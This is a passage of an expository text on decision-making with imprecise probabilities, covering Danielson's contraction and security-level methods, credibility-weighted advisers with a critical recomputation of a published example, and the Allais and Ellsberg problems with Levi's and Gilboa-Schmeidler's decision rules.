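In the protective equipment example, contraction has the opposite effect. Contracting the intervals by 20 per cent lowers the upper limit of the probability from 0.70 to 0.65, but raising the lower limit of the value from 0.40 to 0.45 takes a contraction of 50 per cent. Either change is enough for the strategy to pass, so it passes at 20 per cent. The result is therefore more sensitive to the probability than to the value.

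Contraction has the advantage of varying all the figures at once. Ten intervals have 1,024 combinations of upper and lower ends, too many for an agent to examine one by one. Danielson's thesis applies the same procedure to expected utility. In one example, either of two options could have the higher expected utility with the full intervals, but after a contraction of about 10 per cent the second is better under every remaining assignment.

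A contraction of 13 per cent is how far the agent can shrink the intervals before the result changes, not a probability. It depends on the central point. The midpoint is a questionable choice for small probabilities, which people often compare by ratios. In the example, the midpoint of 0.0425 is more than eight times the lower limit but only about half the upper limit, whereas 0.02 differs from each limit by a factor of four.

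Johansson (2005), in *Methods for Evaluating Multi-Level Decision Trees in Imprecise Domains*, describes another way to interpret the same three figures, in which the agent's belief is strongest at the central point and falls in a straight line towards each end, like the sides of a triangle. The table compares the two approaches for option A with three different central points.

| Central point | Result of contraction | Belief that A passes |
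|---|---|---|
| 0.0425 | Necessary violation above 13% | 1% |
| 0.02 | Necessary violation above 33% | 2% |
| 0.008 | No violation from 97% | 9% |

In the last row, the option eventually passes the test as contraction increases, although the agent is 91 per cent confident that the probability of disaster is above the limit. This happens because a contraction close to 100 per cent leaves little more than the central point. An agent should therefore give more weight to results that appear after a small contraction, and should never take the result at 100 per cent as confirmation of the central estimate.

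The agent can also state an inner interval, which Danielson calls the *core*, that contains the more reliable figures. If the agent considers 0.02 to 0.05 the most credible range for state 3, A fails throughout the core. This is easier to interpret than a percentage, but the agent must make a second judgement about each interval.

### DELTA, DecideIT and UNEDA

Danielson's 1997 DELTA method combines decision frames, contraction and security levels in a single program. DecideIT, which he and his colleagues presented in 2003, added a graphical interface in which the agent draws the decision as a tree. The screen shows the levels of contraction at which each option meets the thresholds in the worst case. The agent can also choose to see the best case or a normal case based on the central points.

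In one example, Danielson and colleagues set the lowest acceptable value at −100 and the highest acceptable probability of a result below it at 0.02. One option meets the thresholds in the worst case without contraction, and another only after a contraction of about 70 per cent. They suggest that an option like the first can be considered completely safe from this perspective. This is too strong, because such an option may still have a probability of up to 0.02 of an unacceptable result, even if all the agent's intervals are correct. They report that people had used early versions of DecideIT for decisions about contracts, investments, insurance and flood management, but they do not report whether the thresholds had improved those decisions.

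The second edition of Danielson's book, from 2025, keeps the main parts of the method. It repeats the thesis's definition of a security level, including the ambiguity about ties. It keeps contraction but adds a factor for each interval so that some intervals can shrink faster than others. The agent still tests security levels by linear programming, subject to the constraints on probabilities.

The book accompanies UNEDA, a software library that Danielson released as open source in June 2025, on the day a US patent on some of its algorithms expired. Anyone, including companies, may use UNEDA, which handles decisions with several stages and several criteria and adds a second way to evaluate imprecise figures. Danielson concedes that the results of a contraction are hard to interpret intuitively, so the newer method assigns a distribution of belief to each interval and calculates an approximate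 distribution for the expected utility.

### How wide intervals affect the result

If an agent rejects every option that possibly violates the thresholds, wider intervals make the agent stricter. Suppose s is 0.01 and two analysts each assess one of two similar factories. The first analyst puts the probability of a disaster between 0.001 and 0.012, and the second puts it at exactly 0.009. The first factory fails and the second passes, even though the midpoint of the first interval, 0.0065, is lower than the second analyst's estimate. If the second analyst had no better evidence than the first, the second factory passed because of false precision.

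This gives anyone who wants an option approved a reason to state narrow intervals. It also puts new technologies at a disadvantage, since honest estimates of their risks are wide. A cautious agent may want this, because new technologies have more potential for unpleasant surprises, but should be aware that the rule penalises options for being poorly understood as well as for being dangerous.

Rejecting only the options that necessarily violate the thresholds creates the opposite problem. If an analyst says that the probability of disaster is somewhere between 0 and 1, this rule can never reject the option, so anyone who wants an option approved has a reason to claim to know nothing.

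It is safer to use both tests. The agent can reject an option that necessarily violates the thresholds, accept one that cannot violate them, and look for more information about the rest. Narrowing an interval without moving either end outwards cannot make an accepted option a possible violation, so honest research can overturn an acceptance only by showing that the original interval was wrong. If there is no time for research, the agent has to decide whether wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the option would be worse. When the unacceptable result is ruin, this favours rejection. In either case, the agent should ask for the evidence behind a narrow interval, particularly if its upper limit is just below s.

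### When probabilities and values depend on each other

The test combines the worst probability with the worst value, even if they could never occur together. Ekenberg and colleagues treat the two sets of constraints as independent, which is what makes a violation simple to detect. Suppose that a river has either frequent small floods or rare large ones, and that the agent doesn't know which:

| | Probability of a flood | Value |
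|---|---|---|
| Small floods | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Large floods | 0.005 | 0.05 |

With r = 0.20 and s = 0.01, a site by the river would pass for both small and large floods. Small floods are too probable but have an acceptable value, while large floods have an unacceptable value but are improbable enough. If the analyst instead enters a single probability interval of 0.005 to 0.03 and a single value interval of 0.05 to 0.30, the site fails, because the intervals allow a flood with a probability of 0.03 and a value of 0.05. To avoid this, the analyst can test small and large floods separately and reject the site only if it fails at least one test.

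Ignoring such a connection makes the test for possible violation too strict, but it can make the test for necessary violation too lenient. Suppose two accidents each have a probability of 0.02, and exactly one would be ruinous, but the agent doesn't know which. The option certainly has a 0.02 probability of ruin and should fail. If the analyst enters a wide interval for the value of each accident, the intervals also allow both accidents to be harmless, so the program finds only a possible violation.

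Probabilities can also depend on each other when a decision has several stages. The original DELTA method applied only to trees with one stage, so an analyst had to flatten a longer tree into a single list of consequences. In Johansson's example of how this can go wrong, an event of unknown probability leads to a gain of 1 or a loss of 1, each with a probability of 0.5, and nothing happens otherwise. The expected utility is exactly 0. After flattening, the gain and the loss have separate probabilities, each between 0 and 0.5, and the program reports an expected utility anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5.

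The same mistake can cause a safe option to fail the thresholds. Suppose a factory will use one of two suppliers, the agent has no idea which, and the probability of an explosion is 0.01 with either. The total probability of an explosion is 0.01, which is just within the limit. In the flattened tree, "first supplier and explosion" and "second supplier and explosion" each have a probability between 0 and 0.01. The program can set both to 0.01 at once, so the total reaches 0.02 and the factory fails the thresholds.

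Johansson prefers to work backwards from the end of the tree. In this example, the analyst would first find the highest probability of an explosion for each supplier, which is 0.01 for both, and then average the two figures, which gives 0.01 whatever the probability of each supplier. With this method, however, the agent can no longer compare consequences on different branches, for instance by stating that an explosion with the first supplier would be worse than one with the second.

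## An agent that relies on reports from other agents

A program that manages a network or a minister with a panel of experts may have to rely on the opinions of other agents, some of whom know more than others. *Imposing security constraints on agent-based decision support* (Ekenberg, Danielson and Boman, 1997) presents a theory for this situation. The deciding agent, human or machine, has a finite set of options and receives reports on them from other agents, its advisers. Danielson's thesis from the same year contains a revised version of the theory with a worked example.

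Each adviser reports how much each option is worth, as an interval or a comparison. The agent then gives each adviser a *credibility*, a weight between 0 and 1, which may also be an interval. The credibilities must sum to 1. If cₖ is the credibility of adviser k and vₖ is the value that this adviser reports for an option, the option's weighted value is

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

This has the same form as expected utility, with advisers in place of consequences, so the agent can calculate it with the same programs.

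### Credibility in place of probability

As with probabilities, the agent has to add up the credibilities instead of checking one report at a time. An option passes if

total credibility of the advisers who value it below r ≤ s

With intervals, the agent looks for the highest total that its information allows, as it does when it tests whether a violation is possible.

In this formula, s now limits a share of the advice instead of the chance of a disaster. A limit of 0.01 is reasonable for the probability of ruin, but as a limit on credibility it gives a veto to every adviser with a weight above 0.01, which is probably everyone on a small panel.

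### Allocating time slots

In Danielson's main example, an agent manages a communications system and has three options. It can keep all time slots open for negotiation (S1), reserve a fixed bandwidth for high-volume users (S2) or lease some of the bandwidth to neighbouring systems (S3). Four advisers report on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Adviser | S1 | S2 | S3 | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.70 | at least 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
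| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.70 | no opinion | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 3 | at least as good as S2 | no figure | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.50 to 0.70 | at most 0.70, and at least as good as S3 | no figure | at most 0.50 |

Adviser 1's credibility cannot reach its upper limit of 0.90, because the other advisers have at least 0.30 in total, so the program lowers the limit to 0.70. It also fills each gap in the reports with the widest interval that the other statements allow. Adviser 2's missing value for S3 becomes 0 to 1, as do adviser 3's values for S1 and S2. Adviser 4's values for S2 and S3 become 0 to 0.70.

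For its central estimate, the program uses the midpoint of each value interval and credibilities of 0.347, 0.159, 0.347 and 0.147. (Each of these lies about 29 per cent of the way up its interval, which makes them sum to 1.) The central weighted value of S3 is then

0.347 × 0.65 + 0.159 × 0.50 + 0.347 × 0.60 + 0.147 × 0.35 = 0.565

The program also calculates the lowest and highest weighted values:

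| Option | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.166 | 0.518 | 0.828 |
| S2 | 0.060 | 0.451 | 0.848 |
| S3 | 0.186 | 0.565 | 0.914 |

S3 has the highest figure in every column, but its lead over S1 depends on an upper limit that adviser 1 did not give. Adviser 1 said only that S3 is worth at least 0.30, so the upper limit of 1 is just the top of the scale. When Danielson lowers this limit to 0.60 to test its effect, the central value of S3 drops to 0.495, below that of S1. S1 has the higher central value for any upper limit below about 0.73. Danielson sensibly recommends spending resources on a better report from adviser 1 about S3.

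He then applies the security test with three value thresholds, without setting a value for s. With r = 0.10, S1 and S2 pass at every level of contraction (the shrinking of all intervals towards their central points), while S3 fails until the contraction exceeds 60 per cent. With r = 0.20, S1 and S2 also fail at first but pass once the contraction reaches about 20 per cent. With r = 0.50, S3 fails at every level. He concludes that S3 seems too dangerous, and the agent chooses S1.

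### Recomputing the security test

The printed data are enough to reproduce the weighted values, but not the results of the security test. With r = 0.10, only adviser 3's report on S1 could be too low, since adviser 2's lower limit is exactly 0.10 and the definition accepts a value equal to r. The reports of advisers 3 and 4 could be too low for S2, and those of advisers 2 and 4 for S3.

The highest total credibility of these advisers depends on which credibility intervals the agent uses. The program prints the full intervals and a trimmed set, in which it cuts the longer side of each interval to put the central figure in the middle. Adviser 3's credibility, for example, runs from 0.20 to 0.70 in the full set and 0.20 to 0.494 in the trimmed set. The lowest weighted values in the table above come from the trimmed set.

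| Option | Full intervals | Trimmed intervals | Central credibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| S2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| S3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

All three options could have bad reports with a large total credibility, so S3 is not the only one that fails. S3 has the lowest total in two of the columns, and in the other its total is only 0.02 above S1's. Treating a value of exactly 0.10 as unacceptable would make S1 and S2 worse and leave S3 unchanged.

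Testing for necessary violation doesn't single out S3 either. No report on any option is certain to be below any of the three value thresholds (0.10, 0.20 and 0.50), so no option necessarily violates them unless the agent sets s at zero and counts ties as failures.

The effect of contraction doesn't match the published result either. Danielson states that at a contraction of 40 per cent, the bad reports on S3 have a joint credibility of up to 0.58. But at that level the lower limit of adviser 2's interval has risen from 0 to 0.20, and the lower limit of adviser 4's from 0 to 0.14. Neither report can be below 0.10, so the joint credibility of bad reports is 0. Even if both reports still counted, the two advisers could have a joint credibility of at most 0.48. The same contraction formula reproduces the program's lowest weighted value for S3 at 40 per cent, 0.349, so a misreading of the formula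 is unlikely to explain the difference.

By this calculation, S1 stops being a possible violation at a contraction of 20 per cent, and S2 and S3 at about 29 per cent. With r = 0.20, the totals on the full credibility intervals are 0.80 for S1, 0.90 for S2 and 0.60 for S3, so S3 again has the lowest total. With r = 0.50, S3 has a bad report even at the central estimates, as Danielson says, but so do S1 and S2. The credibility behind those reports is 0.16 for S1, 0.49 for S2 and 0.15 for S3.

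The published security results therefore do not follow from the published data. The appendix revises two earlier papers, so the figures may come from an older version of the example, but this is only a guess.

The error changes which option the agent chooses. On the full intervals with r = 0.10, no option passes if s is below 0.60, only S3 passes if s is at least 0.60 but below 0.70, and all three pass if s is 0.70 or more. An agent that screens the options and then ranks those that pass by central weighted value will choose S3 whenever any option passes. On the trimmed intervals, it will choose S1 only if s is between about 0.49 and 0.51. Trimming is also questionable in a worst-case test because it discards credibilities that the agent has said are possible.

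This example is not evidence for Danielson's claim that security levels make an agent's decisions more reliable and predictable, though the claim may be true.

### What the weights mean

Credibilities behave like probabilities in the calculation, but Danielson acknowledges that they do not fit the ordinary meaning of "credibility", because they must sum to 1 whether every report is excellent or every report is worthless. He suggests interpreting them as importance weights and describes the total as a weighted report value instead of an expectation.

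The weights are only relative, which affects the security test. Four equally credible experts get 0.25 each, and so do four people who are guessing, so if the reports are the same, the test gives the same result for both panels. An agent that distrusts its whole panel could reserve some weight, say 0.30, for an imaginary adviser with no opinion. But every option would then have at least 0.30 of its credibility in doubt, and with s below 0.30 the agent would have to reject them all, which reflects its distrust accurately but doesn't help it choose.

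A more serious problem is that each adviser reports one overall value for an option. Suppose that all four advisers agree that an option has a 0.95 probability of yielding 0.90 and a 0.05 probability of yielding 0. If each reports the expected value, 0.855, every report is far above r = 0.20. The option passes even with s = 0, although all four advisers know that it has a one in twenty chance of ruin. The test protects the agent against options that some advisers think are bad, but it can miss options that may turn out badly.

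An agent that wants the second kind of protection should ask its advisers for the probability of an unacceptable result. Suppose that an adviser with a credibility of 0.70 puts it at 0.005, and another with a credibility of 0.30 puts it at 0.04. The weighted figure is

0.70 × 0.005 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.0155

With s = 0.01, the option fails, even though it would pass on the more credible adviser's estimate alone. The agent can treat 0.0155 as a probability if it assumes that each adviser's credibility is the probability that their estimate is the right one to use. This assumption is stronger than the claim that one adviser deserves more weight than another.

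### When an adviser has no opinion

In the time-slot example, every lower limit that an adviser stated is 0.10 or higher. The possible violations at r = 0.10 all come from the five intervals where the adviser gave no lower limit and the program filled in 0.

Treating a missing opinion as the interval from 0 to 1 fairly describes what the adviser said, but it gives silence the same effect as a warning when the agent tests for possible violation. Adviser 2 has a credibility of at least 0.10, so if s is 0.05, S3 must fail because this adviser is silent about it, even if the other three are certain that it is worth 1. An option that few advisers have studied is therefore at a disadvantage, however good their reports are. If the agent instead rejects only necessary violations, silence never counts against an option, and an adviser's doubts have an effect only if the adviser states them as numbers.

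Contraction makes this worse. It treats the middle of an interval as more reliable than the ends, but an adviser with no opinion has chosen neither. At 20 per cent contraction, the program sets the lower bound of the missing value at 0.10, and at 100 per cent it sets the value itself at 0.50. An agent that uses contraction should leave these intervals at full width. Otherwise, as contraction increases, it will come to treat the lack of an opinion as mild approval.

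The agent could also leave out the silent adviser and share that adviser's weight among the others. Without adviser 2, the central value of S3 rises from 0.565 to 0.577. But the same adviser would then have different weights for different options. Danielson argues for giving each adviser a single credibility, because if credibilities vary by report and still have to sum to 1, an adviser's more trustworthy report can get less weight than a less trustworthy one. Also, if only one adviser has heard of an option, that adviser's opinion gets a weight of 1, even if the agent thinks it deserves 0.05.

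The agent learns more if it treats an adviser's silence as neither approval nor warning. At the central credibilities, advisers with a total weight of 0.69 say that S3 is worth at least 0.10. The corresponding weights are 0.65 for S1 and 0.51 for S2. The remaining advisers in each case gave no lower limit, and the agent should ask them for one before it rejects anything.

### Strategic reports and shared errors

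Danielson bases credibility on how capable an adviser is of judging the options, but a capable adviser may still have a reason to mislead. For instance, the neighbouring systems that would lease the bandwidth might be among those reporting on S3.

The security test gives such an adviser a simple way to block an option. Lowering a reported value from 0.11 to 0.09 barely affects the weighted value, but with r = 0.10 it moves all of the adviser's credibility below the threshold. If the agent tests for possible violation, the adviser can block the option without lying about the central value, by reporting a very wide interval. It is hard to prove that the adviser isn't really that uncertain.

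An adviser who wants an option approved has a harder task if someone else has already warned against it, but can dilute the warning by bringing in allies. Suppose one of four equally credible advisers values an option below r, so the credibility behind the warning is 0.25. If six advisers who favor the option join the panel and the agent again gives everyone equal weight, that credibility drops to 0.10. An agent with s = 0.10 then accepts the option, although nobody has answered the objection.

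The agent may not know who has a motive to do this. Boman and Ekenberg (2000) point out in *Risk constraints in agent conflicts* that in a complex system it may be practically impossible to determine whether the agents' goals conflict.

Honest advisers can also mislead the agent if they share a source of error. Danielson mentions that the advisers in his example might use established models of network traffic. Suppose such a model has a 0.1 probability of missing a serious fault in an option. If three advisers use different models whose errors are independent, the probability that all three miss the fault is 0.001. If they use the same model, the probability is still 0.1, and the agent learns almost nothing more from three matching reports than from one.

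Adding up advisers' credibilities ignores whether their reports are independent. Suppose three advisers who share a model have a credibility of 0.30 each, and a fourth, who has made independent measurements, has 0.10. If only the fourth values the option below r, the option passes with s = 0.10. The agent can limit the joint credibility of the three to, say, 0.50, which is a linear constraint that the method can handle. The fourth adviser then has a credibility of at least 0.50, and the option fails. To set this limit, the agent has to know that the three share a model, which their reports may not reveal.

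In his doctoral thesis on information from unreliable sources, Staab studies what an agent can do when verifying each report would take too many resources. He proposes three mechanisms and tests them against plausible strategies of malicious sources. In the first, the agent mixes in questions whose answers it already knows. In the second, it learns from experience which sources to trust. The third detects collusion, which is the main threat to an agent that relies on asking several sources the same question.

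Spot checks can expose honest shared errors as well as lies if the known cases resemble the decision at hand, but known cases often don't resemble rare disasters. An adviser can have an excellent record on ordinary network traffic without ever having faced a major failure, so high credibility earned on routine questions is weak evidence that the adviser's reports are accurate in the cases that matter most to a security level.

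## Ranking options by expected utility and worst case together

An agent can use bad outcomes only to exclude options, ranking the rest by expected utility alone, or can let the worst case affect the ranking itself. The philosopher Isaac Levi uses the worst case to choose among options when expected utility does not settle the matter. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin compare options by the lowest expected utility each could have. Itzhak Gilboa, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Michèle Cohen include the worst outcome in the formula for an option's value. The usual tests for such proposals are the Allais problem (1953) and the Ellsberg problem (1961), in which many people's choices conflict with expected utility.

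### The Allais and Ellsberg problems

The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between lotteries 1 and 2 below, and then between lotteries 3 and 4. The table lists the probability of each prize, in francs.

| | 5 million | 1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Lottery 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Lottery 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

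Most people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 and lottery 4 to lottery 3, according to Essid (1997), in *Choix dans le risque et effet de certitude*. No set of utilities fits both preferences. Let 5 million have a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0, and 1 million a utility of m. An agent who maximises expected utility and prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 must have

m > 0.10 + 0.89m, so m > 10/11

but preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires

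0.10 > 0.11m, so m < 10/11

The two preferences together break the *independence* axiom of expected utility, which says that an agent who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. For example, one option could be a sure million and the other a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Combining an 11 per cent chance of playing either one with an 89 per cent chance of a million produces lotteries 1 and 2. Replacing the million in the 89 per cent chance with nothing produces lotteries 3 and 4. By the independence axiom, this change should not affect which option the agent prefers.

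Essid thinks it reasonable to care about the guaranteed minimum, which would explain both choices. Lottery 1 guarantees a million and the other three guarantee nothing, so the larger prize can decide between lotteries 3 and 4. Psychologists call the extra attraction of a sure result the *certainty effect*. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant the problem as an argument about how a rational person should choose, not as a report on how real people do, though an adviser might still dismiss the effect as a mistake to correct.

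Daniel Ellsberg's problem concerns probabilities the agent does not know. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a version with two urns of 100 balls each. The first has 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and the second has black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on.

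No single set of probabilities is consistent with these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from the first urn must think that black has a probability below 1/2 in the second. If they would also rather bet on red from the first urn, they must think the same of red, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. Ekenberg and colleagues report that Ellsberg suggested only that the axioms of expected utility should not apply where the information is numerically imprecise.

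### Security as a second test

In Levi's theory, the agent keeps every probability distribution that the evidence permits. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of these distributions. The agent chooses the E-admissible option with the highest security, which is Levi's term for an option's worst payoff.

Consider the three options from the opening example, where A yields 1.00, 0.60 and 0.00 in the three states, B yields 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, and C always yields 0.60. With the exact probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, only A is E-admissible, so security plays no part and the agent chooses A. Suppose instead that the probability of state 3 could be anything from 0.01 to 0.20, and that state 1's probability falls by as much as state 3's rises. A has the highest expected utility when the probability of state 3 is below about 0.14, and B has the highest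 from there up to 0.20, so both are E-admissible. C would have the highest only if that probability were above 0.43, so the agent drops it. The agent then compares A's worst payoff of 0.00 with B's 0.30 and chooses B.

Plain maximin would have picked C. Under Levi's rule, caution can only decide between options that the agent could also defend by expected utility.

The agent needs the whole set of distributions for this test, not just an interval for each state. Ekenberg and colleagues note that Levi treats two sets as different even if they produce the same intervals. Suppose three experts give three states the probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). A risky option pays 0.5, 0 and 1 in these states, and a safe one pays 0.62 in all of them. The risky option has an expected utility of 0.60, 0.55 or 0.35 under the experts' distributions, and no average of the three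 distributions can raise it to 0.62. But if the analyst records only that each state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the distribution (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) becomes permissible, and the risky option passes the test with an expected utility of 0.65.

### Which payoffs count towards security

An option's worst payoff depends on what counts as a payoff, which Levi lets the agent decide. Ellsberg's problem shows how much this decision can matter. Suppose the agent thinks any proportion of black balls is possible in the second urn, and must choose whether to bet on black from the first urn or the second. Both bets are E-admissible, because the first is better if fewer than half of the second urn's balls are black, and the second is better if more than half are.

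If the payoffs are sums of money, both bets have a worst payoff of $0, so their security levels are equal. The agent could instead treat each possible mix of balls as a state and count the chance of winning, given that mix, as the payoff. A bet on the first urn then has a payoff of 1/2 in every state, while a bet on black from the second has a payoff of 0 if that urn contains only red balls, so the agent prefers the first urn. The same reasoning applies to red, so the agent makes both of the typical human choices.

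*Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) finds good reasons to represent beliefs by sets of probabilities, which makes the Ellsberg choices permissible. They are only permissible, however, until the agent adds another criterion, such as Levi's security test, to break the tie. The paper calls a two-step rule of this kind very plausible.

Allais's problem needs a different treatment because its probabilities are exact. If the agent's utilities are exact too, only one option in each pair is normally E-admissible, and the agent has to follow expected utility. However, Levi also allows an agent to have several permissible utility functions that are not just rescaled versions of each other. Suppose that the agent has not settled whether a million francs has a utility of 0.85 or 0.95:

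| Utility of 1 million | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 | Lottery 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.857 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.105 | 0.100 |

Every lottery is now E-admissible within its pair. If the prizes are counted as payoffs, lottery 1 has better security than lottery 2 because it guarantees a million, so the agent chooses it. Lotteries 3 and 4 can both end with nothing, so the agent may take either. Levi's rule therefore permits the usual pair of choices but doesn't require the agent to choose lottery 4.

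The agent counted money as the payoff in one problem and chances of winning in the other. Someone who can change what counts as the payoff after seeing the options can often get the answer they want. As with a value threshold, the agent should decide what counts as the payoff before comparing the options.

### The lowest expected utility

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) also start from a set of probability distributions, but they add a measure of how reliable each one is. The agent sets a minimum reliability and drops the distributions below it. The agent then finds each option's lowest expected utility under the remaining distributions and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

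Gärdenfors and Sahlin showed that two familiar rules are special cases of this one. If only one distribution is reliable enough, the agent maximises expected utility. If the agent cannot rule out any distribution, the lowest expected utility is the payoff in the worst state, and the rule becomes maximin. Most decisions fall between these extremes, so the result depends on how many distributions the agent drops. Suppose a bet pays 1 if some event occurs and 0 otherwise, and the alternative pays 0.45 for certain. If the agent considers every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 reliable enough, the bet's lowest expected utility is 0.2 and the agent refuses it. If a stricter standard leaves only probabilities from 0.55 to 0.7, the lowest expected utility is 0.55 and the agent accepts the bet.

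Ekenberg and colleagues complain that the measure of reliability is defined too loosely to show where to draw the line. This is a serious gap, because the line decides the choice in the example and an agent could easily draw it to suit an option it already favours.

Gilboa and Schmeidler reached almost the same rule by starting from preferences rather than from beliefs and their reliability. They asked what an agent's preferences must be like for it to behave as if it were comparing lowest expected utilities. The version they published in 1989 has six axioms. Here f, g and h are options, and mixing two options means using a lottery with known probabilities to decide which one to play.

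| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The agent can compare any two options. An agent who finds f at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, finds f at least as good as h. |
| Certainty-independence | If h gives the same result in every state, the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h. |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse. |
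| Monotonicity | If f gives at least as good a result as g in every state, f is at least as good as g. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either. |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent is not indifferent between all options. |

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent ranks each option f by

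min over P in C of [ expected utility of f under P ]

A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. The sixth axiom ensures that only one set C fits the agent's preferences.

Most of the axioms are standard, but a new one, certainty-independence, replaces the ordinary independence axiom. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that an agent can easily picture mixing two options with a constant one, and so is less likely to reverse a preference between them. They also object that ordinary independence ignores *hedging*, the use of one risk to offset another.

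Suppose that an agent is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from Ellsberg's second urn. The agent now tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and on red if it lands tails. This plan gives a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Ordinary independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the plan and a plain bet on black, because the plan only mixes two bets that the agent considers equally good. But many people would pay to remove the uncertainty about their chance of winning. Certainty-independence allows this preference because it applies only to mixing bets with a constant, which provides no hedge. Under uncertainty aversion, hedging between two equally good bets is never worse than taking either one.

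In the proof, certainty-independence reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for constant options, so these options receive utilities in the usual way. Continuity ensures that the agent finds every other option exactly as good as some constant option, so the two are assigned the same value. Certainty-independence also implies that adding the same utility in every state adds that amount to an option's value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a half-and-half mixture of two options is at least the average of their values. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that any way of valuing options with these properties assigns each option its lowest expected utility across the distributions in C.

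The theorem doesn't establish where C comes from. An agent may think it possible that the second urn contains no black balls and still value a bet on black at 0.4, as if the proportion could not fall below 40 per cent. C then reflects the agent's caution as well as its knowledge, so it may not be the set of distributions the agent believes possible. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention another interpretation, in which C contains all the distributions possible in a statistical problem. Under that interpretation, their axioms support Wald's maximin rule.

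### When removing an option changes the choice

The two rules can disagree completely. Suppose that an event E has a probability p somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and that an agent has three options:

| Option | If E occurs | If E does not occur | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | p | 0.20 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

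An agent who compares lowest expected utilities chooses Z, but Levi's rule excludes only Z. If p is 0.5 or more, X has an expected utility of at least 0.5, and if p is 0.5 or less, Y does. Z never has the highest expected utility, so it isn't E-admissible. Levi's rule compares worst payoffs only among E-admissible options, so Z's higher worst payoff doesn't count. X and Y both have a worst payoff of 0, so the agent may choose either.

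Without Y, Z has the highest expected utility when p is below 0.45 and X has the highest when p is above 0.45, so both are E-admissible. Z's worst payoff is 0.45 and X's is 0, so an agent following Levi's rule must choose Z. When Y is available, the same agent may choose X but not Z.

Ekenberg and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. They consider it reasonable that adding an option should not change the order of the existing options, a condition known as the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The lowest-expectation rule satisfies this condition because each option's figure depends only on that option.

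Levi's basic answer is that the agent has no ranking of X and Z that could change. A central principle of his theory in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* (Levi 1986) is that expected utility may fail to rank an agent's options. He bases this on the view, taken from the pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, that people should leave a disputed point open until inquiry resolves it. The agent in the example has not settled whether p is above 0.45, so it has no view on whether X is better than Z. When it chooses Z for the sake of security, it does not rank Z above X, so it doesn't contradict itself if it later chooses X from a longer list.

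There is also a reason to think that Y is relevant to Z. With Y available, the agent can toss a fair coin between X and Y and have an expected utility of

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. This is better than Z for every value of p, and without Y the agent cannot do it. If the agent adds this plan to its list, the lowest-expectation rule also rejects Z, because the plan's lowest expected utility is 0.5. More generally, if an agent can mix its options freely and its set of distributions is closed and convex, a mixture with the highest lowest expected utility is always E-admissible, for the same reason that cautious strategies are best replies to each other in a game of pure conflict. Levi's security test may still favour a different E-admissible option, so the two rules can disagree even then.

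Without a coin, Levi's rule is harder to defend. One of X and Y is better than Z, but the agent doesn't know which, and whichever it picks may have only a 0.2 probability of paying anything. An agent who badly needs 0.45 gains little from knowing that a better option was available. Someone who controls the list of options could also exploit the rule by adding Y to make the agent reject Z, and hope it picks X.

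Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Levi that a rational choice can depend on which other options are available. He argues that an agent facing unclear probabilities should look for a robust choice rather than simply avoid ambiguity. Because robustness depends on the context, he concludes, a reasonable agent may break the usual rules of consistency. This argument is persuasive for an agent who wants a choice it can defend against each permissible distribution, but less so for one who wants protection from a single bad result.

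*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on the same kind of decision, distinguishes two standards. Choosing one option over another is *objectively rational* if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and *subjectively rational* if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. No choice among X, Y and Z is objectively rational, because the ranking of each pair reverses somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Choosing Z over either X or Y is subjectively rational. Levi and the defenders of the lowest-expectation rule can agree about the objective comparisons, but they differ over how an agent should choose when these do not rank the options.

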